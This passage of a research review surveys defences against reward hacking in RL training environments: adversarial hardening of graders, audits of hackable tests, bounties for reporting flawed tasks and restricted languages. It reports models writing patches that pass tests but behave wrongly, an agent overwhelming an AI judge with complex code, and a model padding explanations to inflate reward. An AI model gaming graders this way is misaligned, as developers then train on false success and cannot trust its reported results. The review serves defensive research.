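*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) goes further and caps its rewards for individual steps at zero. It deducts points for things like repeated commands but never awards any for a step, so an agent can't earn points by adding steps. An agent might respond by stopping too early, although that is an inference. None of these studies measures the effect of a cap or a delay separately from the other safeguards.

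### Searching for exploits before training

Adversarial search has the best support from both fields. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each grading program out of the agent's reach. One AI agent then attacked it and another repaired it, over and over. Each repair had to keep accepting known honest solutions. The repair loop used a relatively weak model, and Zeng and colleagues tested the results against stronger ones. For Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, the success rates per attempt were:

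| | Original | Grader moved | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without seeing the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

An attacker who could read the grader still succeeded most of the time. This suggests that developers of training environments should hide their code, which contract developers can't do.

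A search for exploits can miss flaws that a more capable attacker would find. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Repairs can also introduce errors, since 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block bad patches failed on the official fix.

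*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested graders with many altered answers. A deliberately faulty math grader accepted 83.2% of the wrong ones, and a stricter version accepted none. However, a stricter grader may reject correct answers if it recognizes fewer formats. *Gaia2* (2026) also tested its grader with altered answers. During training, an agent had learned to overwhelm the grader's AI judge with increasingly complex code.

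It is less clear how much these faults harm the trained model. Rajan examined 873 solutions used to train an open coding agent and found that 6.9% were probably wrong even though they had passed their tests. But Rajan cites an experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that small models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models and found substantially more hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

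### Bounties

Some contract attackers, including the one who exploited GMX, have returned most of what they took in exchange for a bounty. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes a similar incentive for models. A model that reports a flawed task and explains the flaw would score perhaps 110%, compared with 100% for passing.

If cheating always succeeds, reporting earns more reward than cheating only when the chance that judges accept the report is above 1 / 1.1, or about 91%. If a monitor catches 20% of cheating and gives it no reward, the required chance falls to 0.8 / 1.1, or about 73%. The proposal includes checks on false reports, and LayerZero's experience with paid informers suggests it would need them. Its author describes the idea as untested.

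Companies could also pay outsiders to attack reward code. OpenAI (2026) started a bounty program in March for safety risks in its products, but no 2025 or 2026 study appears to have tested a bounty on training rewards. Outsiders would need access to the code, and attacks would be easier if that code leaked into a model's training data.

### Restricted languages

Restricted contract languages make some questions easier to answer, but ALEX still lost money through a bad rule. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues ran the closest test on rewards in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They built rewards from access rules, which decide whether to allow an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer could check them all and work out exactly which features determined each decision.

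A small language model had to explain the decisions. One faulty grader rewarded it for naming enough features to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Its reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Under the exact reward, the true score rose to an average of 0.871.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had compared the grader with the exact reward on sample explanations. The faulty grader scored the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of pairs and tended to give scores that were too high, which predicted the padding. The simple rules made the fault measurable but did not prevent it. The researchers also applied the audit to 14 public policies, some written in the restricted policy language Cedar, and got similar results. They learned little from training on those policies because the task was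 too easy.

Zarov and colleagues restricted the agent's programming language rather than the grader's. When a task required a program written from scratch in Rust, they banned Rust's "unsafe" features, which an agent could have used to get around their other checks. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have compared reward programs in a restricted language with equivalent ones in an ordinary language, so the case for writing reward code in a restricted language rests mainly on analogy.
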